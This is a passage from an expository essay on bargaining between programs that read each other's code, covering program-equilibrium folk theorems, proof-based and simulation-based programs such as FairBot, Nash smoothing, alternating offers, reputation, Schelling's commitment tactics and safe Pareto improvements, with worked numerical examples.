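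Their folk theorem for two players has a different floor. An outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee by committing to one definite action:

maximin of B = max over B's actions of [ min over A's actions of B's payoff ].

The maximin and the minimax floor are both 0 in the plain pie and both 20 in the grab game. They differ for the trend setter, who can guarantee 2 by choosing a style at random but only 1 with a definite style. Under conditional strategies, the copier can hold the trend setter to 1 with the rule "whatever style you choose, I choose the same". Choosing at random doesn't help the trend setter, because the copier matches whichever style results.

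The lower floor admits some outcomes that programs can't sustain, but the theorem covers only single outcomes, not averages of them. In fight-or-relinquish, both players get at least 2 only when both fight. Conditional strategies of this kind therefore don't help the players in the game where a joint lottery helps most.

### Many stable outcomes and no prediction

Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The versions for programs and devices are similar claims about a game played once. They help determine whether a proposed deal could hold, but they don't predict that the players will reach a good deal, or any deal. In fight-or-relinquish, mutual fighting remains an equilibrium even when the players can use every device in the set, so a fight would be consistent with the theorem.

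Making a model more realistic doesn't necessarily narrow the range of outcomes it allows. Economists had found that a small chance of facing an irrational opponent could explain cooperation in games with a known last round, and their examples had far fewer equilibria than infinitely repeated games. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that by varying the kind of irrationality, however small its probability, they could obtain every outcome in the folk theorem.

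Kalai and colleagues recognize that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They imagine a buyer and a seller in a real estate office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two could probably agree on a contract if they talked first, but it is hard to see how they would do so without talking. The same difficulty arises in fight-or-relinquish. If A's device specifies the even lottery and B's device specifies the one that gives B 8, both players fight and each get 2.

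## Do the agreements survive when the two programs are not copies?

Agreements between copy-checking programs fail over even harmless differences in wording. Suppose both principals want a 60–40 split. A's program demands its agreed share if the texts match and otherwise demands 100, while B's demands 100 if the texts differ and otherwise demands its agreed share. The two rules are equivalent, but because their texts differ, both programs demand 100 and both principals get nothing. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld gives this kind of rewording as an example of what breaks the scheme. People who write complex programs independently, at different times, are unlikely to produce the same text.

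Looser tests of the text don't help much. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider giving the program a list of texts to accept, but someone has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list. A program that looks only for a telltale phrase is easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which several programs did this, and the winner contained such a phrase but defected anyway.

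A program would do better to respond to what the other program is going to demand, but that demand may depend on its own. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, looked for fixed points, outcomes consistent with both programs' rules. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several fixed points or none. Suppose that, in dividing the pie, A demands 60 if B demands at most 40, and otherwise 100, while B demands 40 if A demands at most 60, and otherwise 100. A 60–40 split is consistent with both rules, but so is a clash in which both demand 100. The programs need a definite procedure that leads to the split rather than the clash.

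### Programs that search for a proof

Barasz and colleagues found such a procedure for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. (They credit the central result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.) Critch and colleagues study a version that limits the length of the proof, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Neither paper deals with dividing a pie, but their argument also applies to the demand game. For a share *x*, the program is:

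```
if there is a proof that other_program demands
        at most 100 - x against this program:
    demand x
else:
    demand 100
```

The proof must follow from Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic. These axioms can express facts about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

When two programs of this kind bargain, A's program needs a proof about B's demand, which depends on whether B's program finds a proof about A's demand. Despite this circularity, both programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma version if the search is long enough, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. When Critch and colleagues put that version to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

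Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if P has a proof, then P is true". This sounds trivial, but a formal system can't generally prove it about its own proofs, because it would be vouching for its own reliability. Löb showed that the system can prove such a statement only when it can also prove P itself. In symbols,

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P,

where ⊢ means "the system proves" and □P means "P has a proof in the system". As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out, taking P to be a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if a system of this kind proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

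Now let A's program hold out for 60 and B's for 40. Call the statement "A's program demands at most 60" S_A, and the statement "B's program demands at most 40" S_B. The argument goes as follows:

1. If S_B has a proof, A's program finds it and demands 60, so S_A is true.
2. If S_A has a proof, B's program finds it and demands 40, so S_B is true.
3. A proof of "S_A and S_B" yields a proof of each part. By the first two steps, if the combined statement has a proof, it is true.
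4. These steps use only the text of the two programs and basic facts about proofs, so the formal system can carry them out itself. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves "S_A and S_B".
5. Both searches succeed, and the programs demand 60 and 40.

Barasz and colleagues use the same argument for two differently written FairBots, with cooperation in place of demands. The argument doesn't require the source code to match, so it works even for programs in different languages. They also show that the programs can use different formal systems, within limits.

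The proof of Löb's theorem explains how the programs escape the circle. Critch and colleagues outline it in words, and their outline also applies to the pie. It uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, the programs make the deal." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can check that the proof exists and combine this fact with the sentence to prove that the programs make the deal. The programs then find that second proof and make the deal. So if the sentence has a proof, the programs make the deal. This is the sentence itself, so the reasoning proves it, and the deal follows.

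*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) is the closest published precedent for the demand-game version. In one of its constructions, each program plays its part of an agreed outcome if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise falls back on an equilibrium that the players already had.

Unlike a copy-checker, the proof-based program also makes deals with much simpler programs. If B submits a constant program that demands 40, A's program proves this and demands 60. If the constant program demands only 30, A's program still demands 60, and 10 goes unclaimed. Barasz and colleagues regard the same behavior in FairBot as a defect, because FairBot cooperates even with a program that would cooperate whatever FairBot did.

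The words "at most" affect which divisions are stable. If A's program holds out for 60 and B's for 30, they make a deal, but it isn't an equilibrium, because B could hold out for 40 instead and A's program would still find its proof. So any equilibrium deal between two programs of this kind uses the whole pie. Replacing "at most" with "exactly" brings the wasteful equilibria back. For instance, each program could be written to demand 30 only if it can prove that the other demands exactly 30.

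### What a proof search cannot find

Suppose now that A's program holds out for 60 and B's for 55. A's program searches for a proof that B's will demand at most 40. That statement is false, because B's program can only demand 55 or 100. As Duclaux and colleagues note, a sound system proves only true statements, so the search fails however long it runs. B's program searches for a proof that A's will demand at most 45, and this search fails for the same reason, because A's program can only demand 60 or 100. Both programs demand 100, and both principals get nothing.

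The same thing happens whenever the two shares add up to more than 100, even by a single unit and even if each program understands the other perfectly. The deal fails because the principals chose incompatible shares, which a better search cannot fix.

Compatible shares can also fail if the programs search for a proof of the wrong statement. A seemingly more trusting program demands *x* unless it can prove that the other side will demand more than 100 − *x*, in which case it demands 100. Suppose *x* is 60 for one such program and 40 for the other. If there is a proof that the first will demand more than 60 and the second more than 40, each program finds it and demands 100, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both demand 100 and the deal fails. Critch and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two programs that cooperate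 unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other. Because of Löb's theorem, such programs bring about the outcome they try to prove, so they have to try to prove that they will agree.

Concessions are harder to prove than firm offers. Suppose A's program holds out for 60, while B's first tries for more:

```
if there is a proof that other_program demands
        at most 30 against this program:
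    demand 70
else:
    demand 40
```

A's program never demands 30 or less, so B's search fails and B's program demands 40. That would be enough for a deal, but A's program has to prove that B's search fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one search fails would amount to proving that the system is consistent. A's program therefore demands 100 and the deal is lost, even though B's program demands only 40.

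One solution is to let A's program also assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues use this assumption in PrudentBot, a variant of FairBot that defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. A's program can't use this shortcut when both searches have a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that in a Prisoner's Dilemma match with the same structure, if both programs have the same limit, the outcome depends on an open problem about how long such proofs must be. A's program would find the proof with a much longer search.

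Real programs need a limit on their proof search, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a proof exists. In 2019, the logician and AI researcher Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches. It implies that two FairBots cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result by computer in the proof language Lean. They determined what the programs do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches is impractical.

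Levine lists the required proof length as an open problem and suggests starting with small examples in a weak proof system. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second.

That shortcut works only if the other program is simple enough to reason about. Critch and colleagues accept that their programs reward only cooperation they can verify, so an opponent whose code is too tangled to verify gets no reward for cooperating. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, although it may still be possible to run the network.

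### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used a small amount of randomness to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, his program cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. He also extends the method to other two-player games. A version for the pie is:

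```
with probability ε:
    demand x
otherwise:
    run other_program against this program
    if it demands at most 100 - x: demand x
    else: demand 100
```

When A's program runs B's, the simulated copy of B's program may run A's program again, and so on. At each level, the program has probability ε of acting without running the other, which ends the chain, so the chain eventually ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.05, the average number of simulations is 19, and the chance of reaching 100 is about 0.6%.

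If the shares are 60 and 40, the last program in the chain demands its share without simulating its opponent. The program one level up finds that demand acceptable and demands its own share. This continues to the top, where A demands 60 and B demands 40. If the shares are 60 and 55, the program just above the last one finds the demand too high and demands 100. Every possible pair of demands then totals more than 100, so simulation doesn't help with incompatible shares either.

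The two repairs are compatible. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other, whereas a copy-checker cooperates with neither. The same argument applies to dividing the pie. If A's program searches for a proof and B's runs a simulation, they still agree when their shares are 60 and 40.

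The effect of sometimes acting without looking depends on the game. In the plain pie, it gives a greedy opponent nothing, because a program that demands 60 without looking still blocks any demand above 40. In the game where either side can grab, an opponent can exploit a program that acts without looking. Suppose the deal is 70–30 and B submits a program that always grabs. With a small probability ε, A's program demands 70 without looking, and B takes 80. Otherwise, A's program detects the grab and grabs back, which leaves B with 20. B expects 20 + 60ε, which is no better than the agreed 30 as long as ε is at most 1/6.

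### Grabbing at random

A small ε doesn't make the 70–30 deal safe, however, because B's program can grab at random. Suppose it grabs a third of the time and otherwise demands 30, and ε is small enough to ignore. A's program runs B's once and sees a grab a third of the time. But the simulated run and the real one are separate draws, so A's program often punishes when B keeps to the deal and keeps to the deal when B grabs:

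| What happens | Probability | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the deal | 4/9 | 30 |
| Only B grabs | 2/9 | 80 |
| Only A grabs | 2/9 | 0 |
| Both grab | 1/9 | 20 |

B's average is 33⅓, more than the 30 it would get by keeping to the deal.

Cooper and colleagues turn this weakness into a general test. They study an improved version of Oesterheld's program that simulates the earlier rounds of a hypothetical repeated game and responds to the whole history. Simulating more rounds doesn't solve the problem, because B's program can base its choice on a random number that stays the same in every simulated round. All the simulations then give the same answer, which again may be unrelated to what A's program does.

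For two players, the test compares what a player gains by deviating while the other player keeps to the deal with what that player loses if it keeps to the deal and the other player punishes it. If the gain is larger than the loss, programs of this kind can't sustain the deal without shared randomness.

In the grab game, a side whose agreed share is *d* gains 80 − *d* by grabbing, and loses *d* if it keeps to the deal while the other side grabs. The test therefore rules out any deal that gives either side less than 40. For small enough ε, Oesterheld's program sustains the splits that give both sides more than 40. Copy-checking programs could sustain every split from 20–80 to 80–20, and the test rules out much of that range, including every very unequal deal.

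The reward for grabbing now also affects which deals can be sustained, which it didn't with copy-checkers. If it rose from 80 to 95, each side would need at least 47.5. A proof-based program doesn't have this weakness, because it can't prove that B will keep to the deal if B's program sometimes grabs.

Some of the divisions that simulation cannot sustain are wasteful, so losing them does not hurt the bargainers. In the plain pie, suppose each side takes 30 and leaves 40 unclaimed. B gains 40 by demanding 70 but loses only 30 if A punishes it, so the division fails the test. Any division that leaves more unclaimed than the smaller share also fails. Every efficient split passes, because if either side asks for more, the demands exceed the pie and clash.

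Shared randomness removes most of these limits. Cooper and colleagues let both programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which a joint lottery could supply. The sequence determines how many earlier rounds the programs simulate, so they agree on which round they are in. Each program can also detect and punish the other's use of private random numbers. Such programs satisfy a folk theorem, meaning they can sustain any average of the game's outcomes that gives every player strictly more than its floor. In the grab game, they can again sustain every efficient split that leaves each side more than 20.

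The proof treats the programs as players in a repeated game with discount factor δ = 1 − ε, so a small ε corresponds to patient players. In the repeated game, the side getting 30 in a 70–30 deal needed a δ of at least 5/6, so here ε can be at most 1/6.

When the programs have no shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The theorem again covers only payoffs strictly above the floors. Some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma have this additive structure, such as one in which each player chooses between giving itself $1 and giving the other $3. The demand game doesn't, because the value of a demand depends on whether the two demands are compatible, so success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor guide to bargaining.

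Other simulation-based programs can sometimes do better. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Sending the money and returning $4 fails their test, since player 2 gains $4 by keeping everything and loses only $2 if player 1 sends nothing. But player 1 can submit a program that simulates player 2's program twice and sends the money only if both runs return $4. Player 2's best reply is a program that always returns $4.

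This works because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anything. But in the grab game both players are tempted, so each program has to simulate the other. If each simply ran the other twice whenever it checked, every simulation could start two more. With ε at 0.05, the chance that the process ever ended would be about 5%.

Programs can avoid this by arranging their simulations in rounds, but they still can't sustain every outcome that copy-checkers can. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a game in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. Copy-checkers can sustain cooperation that gives each pirate 10, but simulation-based programs can't do so without shared randomness. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain is still unknown.

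### Taking whatever the other side leaves

All these programs refuse some offers. A principal who mainly fears ending up with nothing might prefer one that never does:

```
with probability ε:
    demand 50
otherwise:
    run other_program against this program
    demand whatever it leaves
```

This fully accommodating program rarely causes a breakdown, but it gives the other side no reason to limit its demand. Suppose A submits it with ε = 0.05, and B submits a constant program that demands 99. A's program demands 1 in 95% of cases and clashes with B's in the rest. B expects about 94, compared with 50 from an even split. If B demands all 100, it expects 95 and A gets nothing.

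Eliminating ε makes this worse for A. If A's program proved what B was going to demand and then took the remainder, B could take 99 or 100 every time. The principals submit their programs simultaneously, but A's choice gives B the advantage of moving first with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B expects A to be accommodating, B can exploit this without seeing A's program in advance, by submitting a program that always demands nearly everything.

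Two accommodating programs don't reliably make demands that add up to 100 either. If both demand 60 instead of 50 when they choose without looking at the other program, each ends up demanding 60 about half the time and 40 otherwise, depending on which program ends its chain of simulations. The two chains are independent, so about a quarter of the time both demand 60 and get nothing. Another quarter of the time both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. Each side averages about 35.

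To protect its principal, a program therefore has to hold out for some share *x*, and neither proofs nor simulations determine what *x* should be. If both programs are proof-based and search long enough, the principals play the Nash demand game. A's principal chooses *x* and B's chooses *y*, and they get those shares if the total is at most 100 and nothing if it is more. The principals no longer have to agree on the wording of their programs, but each still has to choose a number without knowing the other's.

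## What decides among the many sustainable divisions, and what happens when nothing does?

Economists faced the problem of choosing among many possible divisions long before anyone studied bargaining between programs. From the 1950s on, they looked for a small, realistic detail that would rule out all but one of the demand game's many equilibria.

### A pie with a blurred edge

The plain demand game doesn't single out the division that Nash derived from his four conditions. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) quotes the passage in which he proposes to escape the "troublesome" multiplicity of equilibria by comparing their stability. To do this, he smoothed the game so that demands totaling slightly more than the pie can also succeed, with a probability that drops quickly as the total rises. Demands that fit within the pie still succeed for certain. He then let the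 smoothing shrink toward zero and looked at where the equilibria ended up.

Suppose A demands 60 and B demands 40. One more unit would raise A's payoff by a sixtieth and B's by a fortieth, while the added risk of losing everything is the same for both. B therefore has a stronger reason to demand more. Their reasons are equally strong only when their shares are equal.

Let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that demands of *x* and *y* succeed. A chooses *x* to maximise *x* · *h*, and B chooses *y* to maximise *y* · *h*. If a pair of demands maximises *x* · *y* · *h*, each demand is the best reply to the other, because each side can treat the other's demand as a constant. As the edge of the feasible set sharpens, that pair approaches the feasible point with the largest product of payoffs, which is the outcome of the Nash rule.

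Duman and Trockel use a bell-shaped curve, *h* = exp(−(*t* − 1)²/ε), for the probability that the two sides' demands succeed, where *t* is the total demand as a share of the pie and ε sets the amount of smoothing. If ε is 0.01, each side demands about 50.5% of the pie in the only equilibrium, and their demands succeed 99% of the time.

Nash's argument requires the risk of getting nothing to rise gradually from zero, so uncertainty about the pie's size is not enough by itself. Suppose instead that the pie is equally likely to be any size from 99 to 101. Every division of 99 that gives both sides at least 2 is then still an equilibrium, because asking for one extra unit brings a 50% chance of getting nothing.

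An old objection to the smoothing method comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, quoted by Duman and Trockel, who accepted the mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel also show that smoothing selects a different split if the odds of success fall faster for one side than for the other. For example, it selects 60–40 when B's chance of success is always A's chance raised to the power 1.5. Every efficient split that gives both sides something is selected by some version of the smoothing, and they conclude that the even split is no more stable than the rest.

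That goes too far if both sides face the same uncertain pie, because their odds are then equal and only the even split remains. But two bargainers may well disagree about how large the pie is, and the division then depends on their opinions.

### Taking turns under time pressure

Rubinstein's 1982 model relies on impatience. A proposes a split, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, B makes the next proposal, and they keep alternating until one accepts. As in repeated games, δ measures patience. If δ is 0.9, a share of 50 in the next round is worth 45 now.

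Let *v* be the share that a proposer gets. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round, and that prospect is worth δ*v* today. The current proposer has to offer exactly that much and keeps the rest, so

*v* = 100 − δ*v*, which gives *v* = 100/(1 + δ).

When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 52.6 and the responder 47.4, and they agree at once. When δ is 0.99, the shares are 50.3 and 49.7.

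No other split is credible. Suppose a proposer's share could lie anywhere between a lowest value *m* and a highest value *M*. A responder never accepts less than δ*m*, so *M* is at most 100 − δ*m*. A responder always accepts more than δ*M*, so *m* is at least 100 − δ*M*. Subtracting gives *M* − *m* ≤ δ(*M* − *m*), which is possible only if *M* and *m* are equal. (Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, give detailed proofs for models of this kind.)

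Differences in patience strongly affect the division. If A's δ is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, the same reasoning gives A about 71 when A proposes first.

The result depends on ruling out empty threats. B might announce that it will refuse anything below 60, but once A offers 47.4, refusing would leave B no better off, so A ignores the announcement. Even temporary commitments change the result. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, for that round only, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the cost approaches zero and the number of possible rounds grows, the two shares swap. At a δ of 0.9, the first proposer then gets 47.4 and the responder 52.6.

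### Passing for someone stubborn

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) starts from a setting in which a folk theorem leaves the division open. Two equally patient players play a base game repeatedly. At any time, either can accept the other's standing offer, which becomes a binding contract for the rest of the game. Until then, they receive the payoffs from their current actions.

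Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is stubborn, meaning that the player follows a fixed strategy, such as always demanding the same share. Each player announces a strategy at the start. Stubborn players announce theirs truthfully, and calculating players pretend to be stubborn. A war of attrition follows, in which each side waits for the other to give in. The longer one side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn.

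As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each player's expected payoff approaches a single figure, given by a procedure Nash described in 1953. Both sides first choose threats, which are the actions they will take while there is no deal. The threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the Nash rule then divides the gains from a deal. Suppose each round has a pie of 100, and without a contract A can get 30 and B can get 10. If neither side has a threat that shifts these amounts in its favor, the procedure gives A 60 and B 40. A player can secure almost all of its figure by asking for that share, accepting nothing less and carrying out its threat in the meantime.

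The prediction is precise but depends heavily on what the players believe about stubborn players. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, shows this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. If the only stubborn type is a tough one who defects and holds out for 1, two calculating players get 1 each, however rare that type is.

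Now suppose that nine out of ten stubborn players are soft, meaning that they behave exactly like the tough ones until they give in at some random moment. A calculating player who imitates a tough one no longer gets a quick concession, because the other side keeps waiting in case it faces a soft one. By the time the other side gives up that hope, a payoff of 1 is worth only 0.1 in present terms. Imitation therefore gains little, and the players can sustain any division of the total of 2 that gives each of them more than 0.1. Abreu and Pearce exclude this case by assuming that the opening announcements distinguish the stubborn types.

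### What programs do to these results

Nash's and Rubinstein's arguments lose their force when the bargainers submit programs that read each other. This is an inference from Tennenholtz's theorem and the fact that programs are fixed. Neither Nash nor Rubinstein stated it.

In the smoothed pie with ε at 0.01, rounding demands to the nearest hundredth makes the number of actions finite, so Tennenholtz's theorem applies as it does to the plain pie. If A demands 100, B's best reply is to demand about 7, which succeeds about 61% of the time and earns 4.3 on average. That is B's floor and, by symmetry, A's. Programs can therefore sustain every division that gives each side at least 4.3. For example, a copy-checker for 90–10 is stable because B's payoff falls from 10 to at most 4.3 if B changes its program.

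Adding programs takes this game from one equilibrium, close to an even split, to nearly as many sustainable divisions as the plain pie has. As the smoothing shrinks, the floors return to zero and the remaining divisions become sustainable too. Nash's argument would still apply if both principals submitted only constant programs, but neither has a reason to do that when each expects the other to submit a copy-checker.

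The alternating-offers model fails for a simpler reason. Suppose A submits a program that always offers B 30 and rejects any offer that gives A less than 70. A human in A's place would take 60 rather than wait, but the program never reconsiders. B's best reply is a program that accepts 30 in the first round and never settles for less, and A can then do no better than 70. This outcome doesn't require the programs to read each other's code. Rubinstein excluded such outcomes because they rest on threats that a player would not carry out, but submitting a program commits the player to them.

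Reputation works differently because it depends on concealment. In Abreu and Pearce's model, a calculating player gains by passing for a stubborn one, and the other side can find out only by waiting. A program that reads its opponent's source code can see at once whether the opponent will ever give in. The programs therefore don't face the uncertainty that caused the war of attrition, although their principals still do when they decide what to submit.

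### Two agreements and no way to choose

Suppose A and B each choose between two copy-checking programs, one for a 60–40 split and one for 40–60, which demand 100 from each other:

| | B submits the 60–40 program | B submits the 40–60 program |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits the 60–40 program** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **A submits the 40–60 program** | 0, 0 | 40, 60 |

Both matching pairs are program equilibria. But if the principals can't talk beforehand and no custom favors either of them, they can't know which pair to aim for. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each picks at random.

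Let *q* be the probability that B submits the program that favors B. A then expects 60(1 − *q*) from its own favored program and 40*q* from the other. These are equal when *q* is 0.6, and the same calculation applies to B. So each side submits its favored program with probability 0.6, and the results are:

| What they submit | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both submit the 60–40 program | 24% | 60, 40 |
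| Both submit the 40–60 program | 24% | 40, 60 |
| Each submits the program that favors itself | 36% | 0, 0 |
| Each submits the program that favors the other | 16% | 0, 0 |

Talks fail 52% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is 24, much less than the 40 it would get from the agreement that is worse for it. In nearly a third of the failures, both principals were trying to be generous. Neither could do better by switching to another program, because both of the opponent's possible programs demand 100 when they don't recognise the other program's text.

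Adding a fair compromise doesn't necessarily help. If there is a third copy-checker, for an even split, and the principals mix over all three, the probabilities that keep each side indifferent are about 41% for the program that favors oneself, 32% for the even split and 27% for the program that favors the other. Talks now fail 68% of the time and each side expects only about 16, because each extra program gives the principals another way to submit texts that don't match. The even split helps if both principals see it as the obvious choice and submit it for certain. That shared view has to come from outside the game, because neither the payoffs nor the code supplies it.

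These percentages describe one equilibrium and don't predict how often real bargainers would fail. But they show that bargaining can fail even when each principal knows the exact odds of what the other side will submit.

### Best replies to the wrong program

In practice, principals may not know those odds. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, point out that earlier work on program games concentrated on Nash equilibria and so did not examine what happens when the players fail to reach one. They use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium. Each principal has beliefs about which program the other will submit, in the form of probabilities, and submits the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. In symbols, if β_A is A's belief about B's program *q*, then A submits a program *p* that maximises

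the average of U_A(*p*, *q*) when *q* is drawn from β_A,

and B does the same with its own belief. The beliefs may be wrong, and nothing requires one principal's beliefs to agree with the other's.

Their example is the Scheduling Game. Two principals leave it to AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. Principal 1 likes Slot 1 best and principal 2 likes Slot 2 best. Slot 3 is nobody's favorite, but both prefer it to not meeting:

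| | 2 chooses Slot 1 | 2 chooses Slot 2 | 2 chooses Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **1 chooses Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **1 chooses Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Principal 1 thinks that principal 2 is likely to submit this flexible program:

```
if other_program == "always Slot 1":
    choose Slot 1
else:
    choose Slot 2
```

Principal 1 can reasonably expect principal 2 to submit the flexible program, because it gets principal 2 its favorite slot from any opponent willing to give way and avoids a clash with an opponent that won't. But principal 1 can take advantage of this by submitting the rigid program "always Slot 1", which makes the flexible program give way. Principal 2 reasons the same way about principal 1 and submits "always Slot 2". The two assistants then choose different slots, and both principals get 0.

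Moderate beliefs can cause this failure. Suppose principal 1 thinks the other program is flexible with probability *q* and otherwise always chooses Slot 2. Principal 1's rigid program then earns 3*q* on average. Any other text can earn at most 1, because the other program would choose Slot 2 against it in either case. Being rigid is therefore best whenever *q* is above one third. If each principal thinks the other's program is equally likely to be flexible or rigid, both submit rigid programs, expecting to earn 1.5, and both get nothing.

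The meeting would still fail if both principals submitted the flexible program, because neither program would find the rigid text it checks for, and each would choose its own principal's favorite slot. With these programs, the meeting takes place only if one is flexible and the other rigid, so the dispute over whose slot to use becomes a dispute over who should submit the flexible program.

As DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge, subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement, weaker even than the assumption that each side expects the other to be rational and to expect the same in return. With suitable beliefs, a principal can justify a great many programs. The Scheduling Game therefore proves that careful principals with transparent programs can end up with nothing, but it gives no estimate of how often they will. (DiGiovanni and colleagues go on to equip the programs with a way to renegotiate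 when their default choices clash.)

### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling (1956) described the same trap in *An Essay on Bargaining*, arguing that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 for paying any more, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller could get around the bet by finding the third party and paying for the buyer's release, but a submitted program has no third party who could release it.

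Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. If each side knows the lowest terms the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. But if they have to bargain by letter, each is bound on signing, before the other side has received the letter. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

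The program game resembles the exchange of letters because the programs read each other only after both principals have committed to them. A program may correctly predict the clash and still contain no instruction that avoids it.

Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in 1982. As Dutta (2010) describes it, two bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit to a demand. Each knows how much it would lose by backing down later, but not how much the other would lose. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) reports Crawford's finding that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

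A simplified example shows why weak commitments can make a clash unavoidable. Each side can settle for an even split or try to commit to getting 80 out of 100. A fixed probability *s* that an attempt succeeds replaces private costs. If only one side is committed, the other takes the remaining 20. If neither is committed, they split evenly, and if both are, they get nothing.

Suppose *s* is 0.1. Trying to commit then earns a side 53 instead of 50 if the other side doesn't try, and 49.5 instead of 47 if it does. Both sides therefore try, whatever they expect of each other, and both get stuck 1% of the time. At an *s* of 0.5, trying is still better in both cases, and talks fail a quarter of the time. A side that expects the other to try does better by holding back only when *s* exceeds 0.6.

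Programs are at the far end of this scale because a submitted program is certain to stick, so Crawford's conclusion that disagreement is inevitable doesn't apply to them. There are equilibria in which one principal insists on 80 and the other settles for 20, and these never end in disagreement. But each principal would prefer to be the one who insists, and if both programs insist, the disagreement is final. By contrast, in a model by Dutta (2024), conceding carries a penalty but is always possible, so incompatible demands lead to a delay and then a concession.

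DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written in 2026 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the problem to advanced AI systems. In its example, two AIs are in conflict over a resource. Each can create a successor and lock it into demanding 60% of the resource, but the other AI needs time to verify that this has happened. If both act before either has verified the other's move, their locked-in demands add up to 120%.

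The risk of clashing demands depends on how long verification takes and how much the AIs rush to commit first. Suppose each AI locks in a demand for 60% at a random moment within 24 hours, verification takes one hour, and an AI that verifies the other's demand before locking in its own accepts the remaining 40%. The demands clash about 8% of the time. But whoever commits first gets the larger share, so both have a reason to move early. If they both commit at random moments within the first two hours, the chance of a clash rises to 75%.

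An obvious fix is a conditional commitment, in which each AI demands 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni explains that an AI might reject this because the other side, if it can see that the AI would back down, has an incentive to demand more. An AI that expects this will prefer an unconditional demand, for the same reason that both principals in the Scheduling Game chose the rigid program.

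## Can programs limit the loss when their demands clash?

In the Scheduling Game, each principal submitted a rigid program because a rigid program does better if the other side gives way. A principal who likes that gamble won't agree to demand less. But both principals could gain from a change that keeps their demands the same and reduces the loss when those demands clash.

### The same demands with a cheaper clash

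In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) call a change of this kind a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves neither side worse off, whatever their original strategies were.

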